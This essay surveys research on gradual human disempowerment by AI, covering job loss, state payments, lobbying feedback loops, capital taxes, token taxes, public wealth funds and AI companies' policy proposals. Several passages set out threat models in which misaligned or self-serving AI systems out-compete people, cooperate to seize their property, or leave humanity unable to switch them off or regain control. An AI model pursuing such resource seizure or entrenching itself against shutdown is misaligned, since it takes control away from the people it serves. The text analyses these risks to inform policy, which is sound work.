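David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them. He said freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to make a country grow. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He expects that once machines do the work, countries that let people take a meaningful part in government will be at a disadvantage.

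Duvenaud gives a reason democracies might turn against their own citizens. People without jobs would have a lot of free time, and if a state payment was their only income, their best way to get richer would be to campaign for a larger payment to their own group. Today, most protesters have to go back to work. If 30% or 40% of people could block roads all day, he thinks a government would have to restrict protest or collapse. It would also have less reason to let people move freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work.

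The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noticed a tension in this, since Duvenaud expects people to lose political power partly because they will have more time and better tools to use it. Duvenaud agreed, and said the crackdown would come because people had become such effective activists. But a government that fears its citizens this much still has to take them into account, and it may find paying them easier than fighting them. Pensioners, for example, have plenty of free time and depend heavily on state payments, which they defend mostly by voting. Duvenaud also concedes that campaigning can benefit everyone if it makes the total payment larger.

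His claim about competition between states is also missing a step. Elections cost little, and in Christiano's savings model, a country that spends slightly more on its people than its rivals falls behind only slowly. A democracy would fall much further behind if its decisions took so long that a rival gained a decisive lead in an arms race. But a country with strong allies or nuclear weapons can survive without matching every rival's growth.

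The best reply to Duvenaud is that voters will still have power when the change begins. They elect governments, serve on juries and staff the courts, ministries and armies, and they can write protections into law while their work is needed. Drago and Laine also concede that cultures, governments and institutions have a lot of inertia. Research on oil gives this reply some support, since established democracies that struck oil mostly stayed democratic, even though their governments could have bought off or ignored many voters.

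Duvenaud doubts that voters could make much use of this head start. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge, then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it. He also mentions the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new industrialists personally, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Like Britain's kings, they started with most of the formal power and still lost their position. But the aristocrats declined over generations and mostly kept their property, so their history is a better guide to lost influence than to poverty.

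Voters would also need good information and the means to organise. Duvenaud thinks governments might keep fully obedient AI for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted versions. Few people object when an AI system refuses to help build a bomb, but a government could also require it to refuse to help plan a large protest. Citizens would then have AI that followed most of their instructions but wouldn't help them oppose the people in power.

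A constitution works only if somebody enforces it. When a president defies a court today, thousands of officials, officers and soldiers have to decide whose orders to follow, and a president they refuse to obey loses office. If AI systems did these people's jobs and reliably obeyed the president, no one would carry out the court's ruling. If the systems obeyed the law instead, the constitution could be safer than it is now, because no general could persuade them to break the law.

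## How lost income could become a lasting loss of control

People whom neither employers nor the state needs may still live comfortably on state payments or income from shares. Their situation becomes catastrophic if that income stops covering food and shelter, or if they can never regain the influence they have lost. Either can happen without the other, so each needs its own explanation.

### Comfort without influence, and the loss of both

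In the comfortable case, relative disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues describe a booming economy in which people's share of spending and decisions shrinks until almost all activity consists of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that mean nothing to people. If every AI system obeys its owner, some owner must have wanted these calculations, but most people did not. The paper compares this to the present-day situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools and digital media have helped many of them make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. The comparison leaves out how they became marginal, largely through conquest and the loss of their land.

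In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Kulveit and colleagues expect that thinking could become cheap while land and energy become expensive. A family might then have endless films, games and artificial companions for almost nothing, but not be able to pay for heating or a home.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute without any sudden event. Suppose a person receives $20,000 a year from the state and needs $5,000 of it for basic food, housing and energy. The payment rises by 2% a year, but competition from AI-run firms raises the cost of these necessities by 7% a year.

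| Year | Payment | Cost of necessities | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $24,380 | $9,836 | $14,544 |
| 20 | $29,719 | $19,348 | $10,371 |
| 30 | $36,227 | $38,061 | −$1,834 |

In the first ten years, the amount left over after necessities falls by only 3%, and the person may feel richer because many other things are getting cheaper. After about 29 years, the payment no longer covers necessities. Someone whose income also grew by 7% a year, perhaps from shares in AI companies, would still be spending only a quarter of it on necessities.

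### How firms' gains could weaken the rules

A government could prevent this by raising the payment or controlling prices. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that the firms that profit from replacing people could use those profits to stop it.

A lender that replaces its loan officers with AI, for example, spends some of the savings on lobbying against a law that requires a person to review every refusal, and on advertisements that make the law look outdated. Once the government repeals the law, the lender dismisses its reviewers too and has more to spend on opposing the next law. Nobody needs to plan the whole sequence, and the AI systems only have to do their jobs. The paper's historical example is the tobacco industry, which used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

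Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each round brings in. Suppose the lender saves $100 million and spends 2% of every gain on lobbying. If each dollar of lobbying wins looser rules worth $20, the first round brings in another $40 million, the next $16 million, and so on. The total gain is

$100 million / (1 − 0.02 × 20) = about $167 million

and the loop then fades out. If each dollar wins $60, the first round brings in $120 million and the next $144 million, and the gains keep growing until no rules worth removing are left.

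Nobody has measured this return for AI firms. It would probably fall over time, because firms would get rid of the least popular rules first. Looser rules also help a firm's rivals, so each firm would rather let the others pay for the lobbying, although trade associations exist partly to solve that problem. Unions, consumer groups and voters also push back, but they fund this largely from wages, so replacing workers with AI would weaken their opposition as well as enrich the firms that lobby.

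In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson notes that the economy, culture and the state start out serving people fairly well, and asks why they wouldn't instead keep one another that way. They might if most households owned enough AI capital to replace their wages, because those households would then have much of the money available for lobbying. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise links the feedback loop to concentrated ownership, which could turn economic power into political power.

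Culture matters to the loop because voters defend a rule only if they still want it. One of Kulveit's co-authors, replying to Davidson, said the most worrying possibility was that people would come to believe in giving AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible. Davidson thinks people with money would reject ideas that harm them, since they choose what to read and watch and tend to copy others who are visibly doing well. Kulveit answered that culture also shapes what people want. He pointed to anonymous social media accounts whose owners have hardly any money but influence what one of the world's richest men thinks.

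Another reader doubted that money would decide such a contest. If one side paid for 99% of AI-made content and the other for 1%, their content might still be about equally engaging, because a small budget may be enough to make content as engaging as it can get. This objection is good if people choose what they see, but much weaker if a few companies decide what appears on everyone's screen.

Kulveit and colleagues add that if the state distributed AI income, people would rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

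### From redundancy to physical danger

Scarce land can push wages below what a person needs to live on, and competition for resources can also hurt people who no longer earn wages. If a data centre can earn 60 cents from a unit of electricity and a household can afford only 30 cents, the power company sells to the data centre. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar bidding for land and raw materials. They also cite Korinek and Stiglitz's warning that people might become too weak to defend their property rights, in which case even owning land could fail to protect them.

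Firms could also stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on. Suppose a factory that makes a medicine costs $100 million a year to run, however much it produces. With a million customers, each has to pay $100. If only 100,000 can still afford the medicine, the price rises to $1,000, which drives away more of them, and eventually the factory closes. Then even people who still have money can't buy the medicine. Cheap AI engineering would help, because it could make small factories practical, but somebody would still have to want to build one for customers who can pay very little.

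*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a pathway that ends similarly, with people unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper concludes that much of the protection would have to come after the AI is built, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

Critch estimates a 50% chance that humanity will cede control and die out. In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he places 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040, and expects pollution, resource depletion or war to kill the last people between 2040 and 2050. That is a very short time for so many protections to fail.

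Feeding and housing people would be cheap for a rich economy, though perhaps not as cheap as it seems. In the earlier example, where landowners received 30% of output, setting aside a tenth of the land for food and homes would reduce output by about 3%. Because land stays scarce, that percentage would not fall as the economy grew richer. A legislature could require the land to be set aside, or owners with a few per cent of the world's income could pay for it.

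Large numbers of people would starve only if their savings and state payments ran out, legislatures failed to protect them or couldn't enforce the law, and nearly all the rich refused to help. This is hard to imagine in a wealthy democracy that has AI companies to tax, but easier in a poor country that has none. Its people couldn't vote in the countries that receive the income from AI, and would have to buy food and fuel at prices set by much richer buyers. War could also remove people's protection, because a government that fears defeat may take land and energy for its army.

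Davidson tried to construct a story in which everyone dies. It unfolds over many decades, as people come to see AI systems as humanity's superior successors or deny that humans are in danger. He finds cultural change on this scale unlikely, partly because older generations would no longer die off and make way for new ideas. A commenter answered that rulers might not want people dead but could still prefer other uses for the resources people consume. They might, for example, make everyone live as software because that takes fewer resources. Another participant replied that supporting everyone alive today would take very few resources, even if each person could have up to eight children, though stricter limits on children would be necessary later.

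### What would make the loss permanent

People can have very little influence for a long time and still recover it. General Franco ruled Spain from 1939 until his death in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing both meaningful influence over its future and every realistic means of restoring it. The paper represents current influence on a scale from 0 to 1 and treats the chance of avoiding permanent loss as a separate quantity, so a country could score close to 0 today and still have a good chance of recovery. It doesn't estimate either quantity.

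They add that a failure to recover by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. In 1970, Spain had been a dictatorship for 31 years, but that was poor evidence that it could never be a democracy. Anyone who calls a loss of control permanent has to explain why no realistic way of regaining it would ever work. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly defines humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset its goals. Many sensible decisions to delegate could together remove that ability, even if no single decision did.

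Lost skills are one obstacle to recovery. Suppose careers last 40 years and a profession stops training newcomers. After 20 years, half of its experts have retired, and after 40 years nobody is left who could teach the work from experience. But AI systems that do the work well could probably also teach it. If they obey people who want to relearn it, lost skills make recovery slow and expensive but not impossible.

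Dependence on an AI system is harder to escape than a dangerous system that people can switch off. Switching off a dangerous system works if people notice the danger in time, can find every part of the system, and don't cause something worse by stopping it. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that keeps the legal right and the physical means to switch off a system but has no other way to provide an essential service. Suppose people working by hand could deliver only 60% of a city's food. The city government could still switch off the system, but everyone would know it wouldn't dare, so the threat would give it little power over whoever runs the system.

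To avoid this, Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise and independent backups, and testing the switch between the main system and the backups. Backups that rely on the same AI model or data centre as the main system could fail along with it. A city could also rebuild its backup over several years while the AI system kept delivering food. Dependence alone therefore delays recovery, but it lasts only if something prevents the rebuilding.

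A small group that controlled the law and commanded loyal automated forces could prevent other people from regaining control. It could ban independent backups, refuse to let people retrain, and block any law that threatened its position. Franco's regime changed partly because he died and the officials who followed him chose to reform it. If AI systems kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions, later officials might not have that choice. Foreign rivals or disputes among the rulers could still bring such a regime down, so the claim that it would be permanent needs its own argument. Kulveit and colleagues mostly show that the familiar ways of regaining control would become harder, although they call the loss effectively irreversible.

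Redundancy also makes it harder to recover from a single loss. A commenter replying to Davidson on Kulveit's behalf noted that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. If everyone lived on investments or state payments, one seizure of those assets could do damage that people could no longer repair by working.

People might also voluntarily give up their ability to regain control. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagined a person who gets a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for then letting an AI system do as it pleases with everything they own. Others might feel they had to accept similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that an owner with aligned AI could leave the property to a system that would keep representing their interests. Anyone who cared about the distant future could do this, but the co-author worried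 that people under pressure often don't care about it.

### Whether people would react in time

Davidson suggests putting off most work on gradual disempowerment. It would unfold in public, so people would understand it much better once it began, and they could use powerful AI to design a response. If everyone's survival were at risk, everyone would also have a strong reason to act. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might become obvious only when it was too late, and its organisers would resist any attempt to stop it.

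That reasoning works better for absolute than for relative disempowerment. In the state payment example, the person loses almost nothing in the first ten years, so voters have little reason for alarm when they are best able to act. A commenter on Davidson's essay similarly suggested that AI advisers might warn people clearly about impending death but not about a future that was merely much worse than it could have been.

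People could also become less able to respond while the evidence accumulates. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose their reason to care about citizens. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that aviation, nuclear energy and medicine improved their safety rules through experience. But institutions can improve and still fall behind if technology changes faster. Waiting therefore makes sense for measures that people could adopt just as easily later, but not for those that depend on bargaining power they may soon lose.

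Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that makes it worse but leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse it. In these accounts, society appears to slide towards disaster without much opposition, which he finds implausible given how people reacted to earlier technologies.

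The process Jedlička describes begins with how people interpret events. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people may respond to what they believe about AI before most of its effects occur. Jedlička notes that whether AI really caused a company's layoffs may matter less than whom the public blames. People could therefore still react strongly even though the evidence for AI job losses is weak so far.

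Shared beliefs can then turn into organised movements. Jedlička imagines "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or freedom, facing "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the industry. People who grow attached to AI companions could strengthen the loyalists, while people who rebel when a system seems to restrict their choices could strengthen the radicals. He also expects displaced professionals to organise better than most workers did in earlier waves of automation.

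The outcome would differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. Early choices can also be hard to reverse, as when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over track width. Jedlička therefore expects many possible paths instead of a single worldwide decline. Even one powerful country that kept people in charge could preserve a way for others to regain control, provided its rivals didn't overwhelm it.

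He calls the breaking point a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens because people expect AI to transform the world and that is large enough to redirect AI development. Predicting a technological revolution could even prevent it. He concedes that the timing is very hard to foresee, and that disempowerment could continue quietly for a long time before unrest began.

This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline and confident dates such as Critch's, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The British government sent troops against them, and the machines stayed. He accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently, and that people could still lose control of AI for good. He means his historical cases as illustrations,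 so we can't use them to estimate how likely a successful reaction is.

*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that people who had lost their jobs could react effectively. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, argues that AI systems good enough to make people unemployable would also be better than people at investing, political strategy and persuasion. Mass unemployment would then be only the most visible sign that people were losing every kind of contest for resources. AI could kill people in one deliberate attack or ruin them through countless ordinary transactions and campaigns. Grace grants that the loss of work alone would cause enormous upheaval but probably not extinction.

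Jedlička's argument assumes AI agents with misaligned goals of their own. If AI systems obey their owners instead, their political skill serves whoever owns them. A protest movement could use AI too, but a company or government with far more computing power would probably plan and persuade better. This advantage could defeat the reaction she expects and leave many people poor and powerless. It wouldn't kill everyone unless nearly all the owners wanted that or no longer controlled their systems.

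The two risks remain connected if alignment is good but imperfect. In the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter observed that even serious misalignment might not be catastrophic while the economy still needed people. Today, an AI-run food company that neglected its human workers would soon have nothing to sell, but if it no longer needed workers, it could neglect people and keep running.

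## Taxes, transfers and shared ownership

A company that needs no workers still has a reason to serve anyone who can pay. Once wages are gone, people can get money from the state, charity or something they own. Some of these sources, but not all, might also give them a say in how the economy runs.

### Why inequality could grow without limit

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more than others and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich saved more, returns fell and wages rose. For example, when there are more hammers than hands to use them, another hammer earns little and workers earn more.

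Robots that can do every job don't need human workers, so they stay useful as their numbers grow. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and income becomes as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%. About half of the bottom half's wealth is in real estate, mostly their own homes, which add nothing to an automated economy.

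If everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

But the rich would probably save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Suppose one family is ten times as rich as another, earns 10% a year on its wealth and reinvests four-fifths of that, while the other earns 7% and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 8% a year and the second by 3.5%. After 50 years the first family is 84 times as rich, and after 100 years about 700 times. Large investors can already buy into young companies that small investors can't. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now.

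Fortunes would also break up less often. Today, founders of new companies overtake old wealthy families, but an AI entrepreneur would itself be part of somebody's capital. Poor countries would stop catching up with rich ones, because they now catch up mainly by giving their workers better equipment.

Trammell and Patel conclude that hardly anything except a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could stop this. In notes from January 2026, they concede that a consumption tax could equalise what people have left after tax, but they still prefer to redistribute capital itself because ownership brings power as well as income. They would tax large inheritances most heavily, since people tend to care less about what they leave to their heirs than about what they will spend themselves. Taxes on land and other natural resources would not discourage saving, but these resources earn only about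 5% of world income, which limits the revenue they can raise.

### Who would pay a tax on capital

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that workers could end up paying for a tax on capital. He assumes that people save only if they can earn some minimum return after tax. If a tax pushes the return below that minimum, they save less, and capital becomes scarcer until the return rises back to the minimum. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall.

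In a model economy with an output of 100, workers receive 60 and owners 40 (output = capital^0.4 × labour^0.6). Savers insist on 4% a year after tax, and 6% of capital wears out each year, so capital has to earn 10% before wear. If the government takes half of the return left after wear, capital has to earn 14%. In the long run, capital falls by 43%, output falls to 80 and wages fall to 48. The tax raises 9, so workers end up 3 worse off even if they receive all of it.

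Albrecht adds that the damage is greater when machines can easily replace people, because firms then cut back more on capital when its cost rises. Trammell and Patel's prediction of extreme inequality depends on capital multiplying and moving freely, which also makes it hard to tax. A worldwide tax would stop owners from avoiding it by moving capital abroad, but they could still respond by saving less.

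This objection applies only if people still earn wages. If machines do everything, people without capital gain whatever a capital tax raises, although the economy grows more slowly. Albrecht doubts that the economy will reach that point. For capital to outgrow wages forever, its return must always cover what savers demand plus what the equipment loses in value, however much capital already exists. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33%. He says the economy could instead spend a long time with capital earning perhaps 50% to 70% of income, and a capital tax would hurt workers during all of that time.

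His case is therefore strongest for taxes that governments might introduce soon, and weakest for an economy in which people are already redundant. It also assumes that people save less when returns fall. Very rich people who couldn't spend all their income might keep saving at almost any return, and then the tax would fall on them.

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks automation would make the economy so rich that a very small tax could support everyone, provided people kept control of the government. He would happily live in such a world even if someone else owned a galaxy. But he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into political power, which a small tax would do little to prevent.

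### Capital flight and property rights

Faster growth would also make it easier to move capital abroad. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories where they are but puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax country after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%. Robot factories also don't need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere.

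Large countries can now put pressure on tax havens. In 2010 the United States used the threat of a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks to break Swiss banking secrecy. Today's havens have small economies because they have few people, but an automated haven could attract enough capital to outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Mowshowitz is less worried, because he says major powers can restrict the movement of capital and impose their will on smaller countries if they choose, although those powers may no longer answer to voters. He also thinks most threats to leave over ordinary taxes are bluffs, but he makes an exception for wealth taxes and expected one proposed in California to drive out the technology industry.

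Mowshowitz mainly objects that Trammell and Patel take human property rights for granted. If AI systems could own property, those told to maximise returns would out-invest everyone else, and might eventually cooperate to seize what people had left. This danger comes mainly from AI that serves itself. If AI obeys its owners, property lasts as long as the people who control the courts and the police choose to protect it. That could be a problem for the rich too, and Mowshowitz notes that a heavy wealth tax is a mild breach of property rights.

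Trammell and Patel think people might keep political power without being needed for production, because the ability to cause destruction can also force governments to listen. In a comment on their essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. He added that if such threats did work, governments would see a large, free population as a danger to be reduced. This reply seems right, so elections and laws seem more promising than threats as ways to keep capital taxes in place.

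### Taxes on spending and on AI use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, would start with spending instead of capital. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to a disclosure published with Korinek and Lockwood's paper.) They first show how little governments could raise from wages. The most that a tax on work can bring in, as a share of GDP, is

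*s* / (1 + *εs*)

where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly people reduce their work when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46% of GDP when workers receive 60% of income, and 9.5% when they receive 10%. US taxes of all kinds come to about 25% of GDP. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no tax rate on wages could raise that much.

A consumption tax reaches income from any source. At a rate of 25%, $125 buys $100 worth of goods, whether people spend the money now or invest it and spend the proceeds later, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. The tax also cuts what existing wealth can buy by a fifth, which makes it work like a one-off 20% wealth levy. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a rate of 37.5% could replace all current US tax revenue.

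But the tax raises little from owners who spend little. Someone who earns $1 billion, buys $1 million of goods and reinvests the rest would pay $250,000. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect a second stage, in which AI-run businesses reinvest most of what they produce and governments have to tax their capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4%. Capital that would grow by 20% a year untaxed would still grow by about 15% at that rate. A 50% tax would raise far more in the first year but would shrink the capital by 40% annually. Under slightly different assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate is 11%.

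The model assumes that the government still acts on people's behalf and can make the owners of all this capital pay. A government could use it to calculate how much to take, but it can't show whether a government would still be willing or able to take it.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies usually bill customers by the number of tokens their models process. With a 10% tax, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 it bills. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies or data centres would receive revenue too.

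AI companies would have a reason to under-report their token counts. *Position*, the later conference version, suggests that the cloud companies running the models should count the tokens independently. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. The paper acknowledges that the first two methods don't work reliably yet. Anyone could avoid the tax by running a free model on their own hardware.

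They exempt AI that businesses use in production, following Korinek and Lockwood, who want to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI would therefore pay nothing, while a customer who chats with an AI system at home would be taxed. The automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* would instead charge the insurer. Even with the exemption, governments could collect from the insurer's customers through an ordinary consumption tax.

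A country that acts alone in taxing foreign AI companies may also face retaliation. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, since the European Union has managed to regulate technology companies despite American opposition.

The table compares these taxes with three ways of passing income on to people.

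| | What the government taxes or shares | Who can avoid it | If one country acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital tax** | Wealth or the income from it | Owners who invest abroad or save less | New investment goes elsewhere |
| **Consumption tax** | What people buy | Owners who reinvest nearly everything | It mostly works, because people shop where they live |
| **Token tax** | AI services sold to consumers | People who run their own models | It can collect from foreign companies but risks retaliation |
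| **Cash transfer** | Tax revenue | Anyone who can avoid the underlying tax | It lasts as long as the revenue does |
| **Public wealth fund** | Returns on shares the state owns | Companies that don't sell shares to the public | It can buy shares in foreign companies |
| **Individual shares** | The shares themselves | Companies that don't sell shares to the public | People can own shares in foreign companies |

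### What a public fund could pay

Suppose a public fund owns 20% of all capital, and capital earns 90% of national income. The fund then receives 18% of GDP, so it can pay each person 18% of GDP per head. If GDP per head has grown fivefold, the payment equals 90% of today's GDP per head, or roughly $80,000 a year for every adult and child in the United States.

In practice the payment would be smaller. Part of GDP goes to replacing machines that have worn out or become obsolete. If replacement takes a third of the income from capital, the fund can pay only 60% of today's GDP per head without running down its holdings. The fund would also have to reinvest to keep up with other owners. If their capital grows by 5% a year while the fund pays out everything it can, people would receive the same amount each year, but the fund's share of all capital would fall from 20% to below 9% in 20 years.

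The fund would often be the largest shareholder in big companies, and could vote against a board that was harming the public. But officials would cast those votes, so citizens would control the companies only as well as they controlled the officials. If the government gave the shares to individuals instead, no official could vote them as a bloc. But each person's vote would be negligible in a country of 300 million, and most people would probably let a fund manager vote for them. Either arrangement would give citizens much more money than power, unless they organised to vote together.

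Individuals can also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, because nobody could earn it back by working.

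In Patel's *Economics of AGI* interview, Imas said that the main difficulty with giving people individual shares is choosing which ones. If everyone got shares in Anthropic and a robotics company then took over its market, people could be left with nothing. Trammell suggested that governments raise money with a broad tax and use it to buy shares. They could buy across the whole stock market, but this would miss private companies, where much of the growth may happen. Imas added that universal capital takes time to produce returns, so it wouldn't help someone who loses a job in six months. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, could help as soon as it became law.

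### How easily a government can stop paying

Alaska's Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil income and has paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee the dividend. Under a formula in state law, the 2016 dividend would have been about $2,050, but oil prices had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it to help close the budget gap. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year because the legislature has to approve the dividend annually, like other spending. Residents received $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, but only $1,000 in 2025. Between 2016 and 2025, the fund grew from a little over $50 billion to more than $80 billion.

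The money cut from the dividend helped pay for public services in a state with no income tax, so residents may not have lost overall. But legislators made the cut even though the fund was growing and the recipients could vote. A government that no longer needed its citizens could cut such a payment much further.

A government can cut a cash transfer simply by leaving it out of the next budget, or by keeping it the same while prices rise. To take away people's shares, it would have to pass a law to seize them or tax away the income from them, and the owners could go to court. Wealthy investors would also have a reason to resist, since the government might take their shares next. Imas prefers universal capital to a basic income for this reason.

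Individual shares protect people better than transfers while courts and voters can still restrain the government. Under Britain's Child Trust Fund, the government usually paid £250 into an account for each new baby. A new government ended the scheme for children born from January 2011 onwards, but children who already had accounts kept them. In 2008, however, Argentina's government took over its citizens' private pension accounts, worth more than $20 billion, and promised them state pensions instead.

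### What the AI companies propose

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would invest in those companies and in others that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens (The Next Web, 2026). The company says this would give people "a stake in AI-driven economic growth", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Advocates Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending for New AI Era* (2026). But people who receive cash from a fund have no shares to vote with or sell, and their payments could be cut, as Alaskans' were.

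OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested that every leading AI company put 5% of its shares into a fund that pays both the government and citizens, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. That blog post calls the idea a bad bargain. If these companies came to own half of all capital, and the other assumptions of the fund example held, 5% of their shares would pay each person about 11% of today's GDP per head, before allowing for wear. That would be welcome extra income, but few people in rich countries could live on it.

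Anthropic published its own proposals in June 2026. They cover US unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unspecified "unprecedented" level, according to the Associated Press (2026). The rate at the time was 4.3%. At 5%, Anthropic proposes investment accounts for individuals and insurance against lower wages, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. At 10%, it would expand unemployment insurance and encourage firms to replace workers more gradually. It would turn to new taxes, basic income, wealth funds and shared ownership only at the highest level. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the company is less certain about the right answers for that case.

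According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. The company also committed $200 million to research on such policies. Most companies wouldn't go this far in proposing taxes on themselves, but the proposals don't specify rates, and no government is obliged to adopt them.

The United States has enacted a small version of universal capital, though not because of AI. Under a law passed in July 2025, the federal government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, the deposit would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years. Even at 20% a year, it would reach only about $27,000, which might cover a year's living costs but wouldn't replace a lifetime of wages.

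### Why the timing matters

Anthropic's plan would give people some capital early but would wait for unprecedented unemployment before introducing new taxes. Waiting avoids taxes that may never be needed, but by then most people would have less bargaining power. Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing earlier, by improving the collection of consumption taxes and buying shares in AI companies. They see the shares as insurance because they would gain value if AI replaced workers, just as revenue from wage taxes fell, and would still earn the state a modest return if AI disappointed.

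A fund also takes a long time to build. If all capital is worth four times annual GDP, a government that spends 2% of GDP a year on shares and reinvests the returns buys about 0.5% of all capital each year. It would need roughly 40 years to own 20%. If investors expect AI to raise profits, share prices will rise in advance and the same money will buy less.

A government could give the fund a 20% stake in companies immediately by making them issue it 25 new shares for every 100 that already exist. Korinek and Lockwood say that a one-off levy on existing wealth would do less damage than a permanent tax on the returns to capital, provided nobody expected it. But investors might fear that the government would repeat it, and many would call it expropriation. Investors would lobby against it, and the longer a government waited, the larger the share of national income they would have to spend on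 stopping it.

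## Rules that keep people in charge and slow the race

Even if people live well on shares or state payments, AI systems could still run the firms and public offices that affect them. A government could require firms to leave some decisions to people, or slow the development of AI so that society has more time to adapt. Either policy is a burden to follow, so each firm or country gains by dropping it, at least until its rivals do the same.

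### Four groups of proposals

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring and strengthening people's influence, limiting AI's, and studying how whole institutions could keep serving people.

To measure AI's influence, statistics offices could report its share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital. Regulators could track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend unsupervised. Researchers could study how much popular content comes from AI. They could also study how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

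California will soon collect a little of this information. From January 2027, an employer that makes mass layoffs because of automation must report how many people are losing their jobs, which occupations they work in, and which tasks will be automated. A state agency will publish summaries. But a firm that shrinks by no longer hiring juniors won't have to report anything. Data on who makes decisions would be even less reliable, because a firm whose clerks click "approve" on everything could report that people make all of its decisions.

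Legislatures could limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, keeping AI out of some fields, and barring AI systems from owning assets. They could also tax AI revenue and use some of the proceeds to subsidise human work in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to "serve mostly as stopgaps". Each limit sacrifices something valuable, and the more it sacrifices, the more firms gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence.

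To strengthen people's influence, parliaments could make democratic procedures faster and more representative, and require AI-drafted laws to be understandable. Developers could build AI representatives for individuals and forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. More direct democracy might not help, because AI-made culture could change what voters want. If the state policed that culture to protect voters, officials would gain control over what citizens read.

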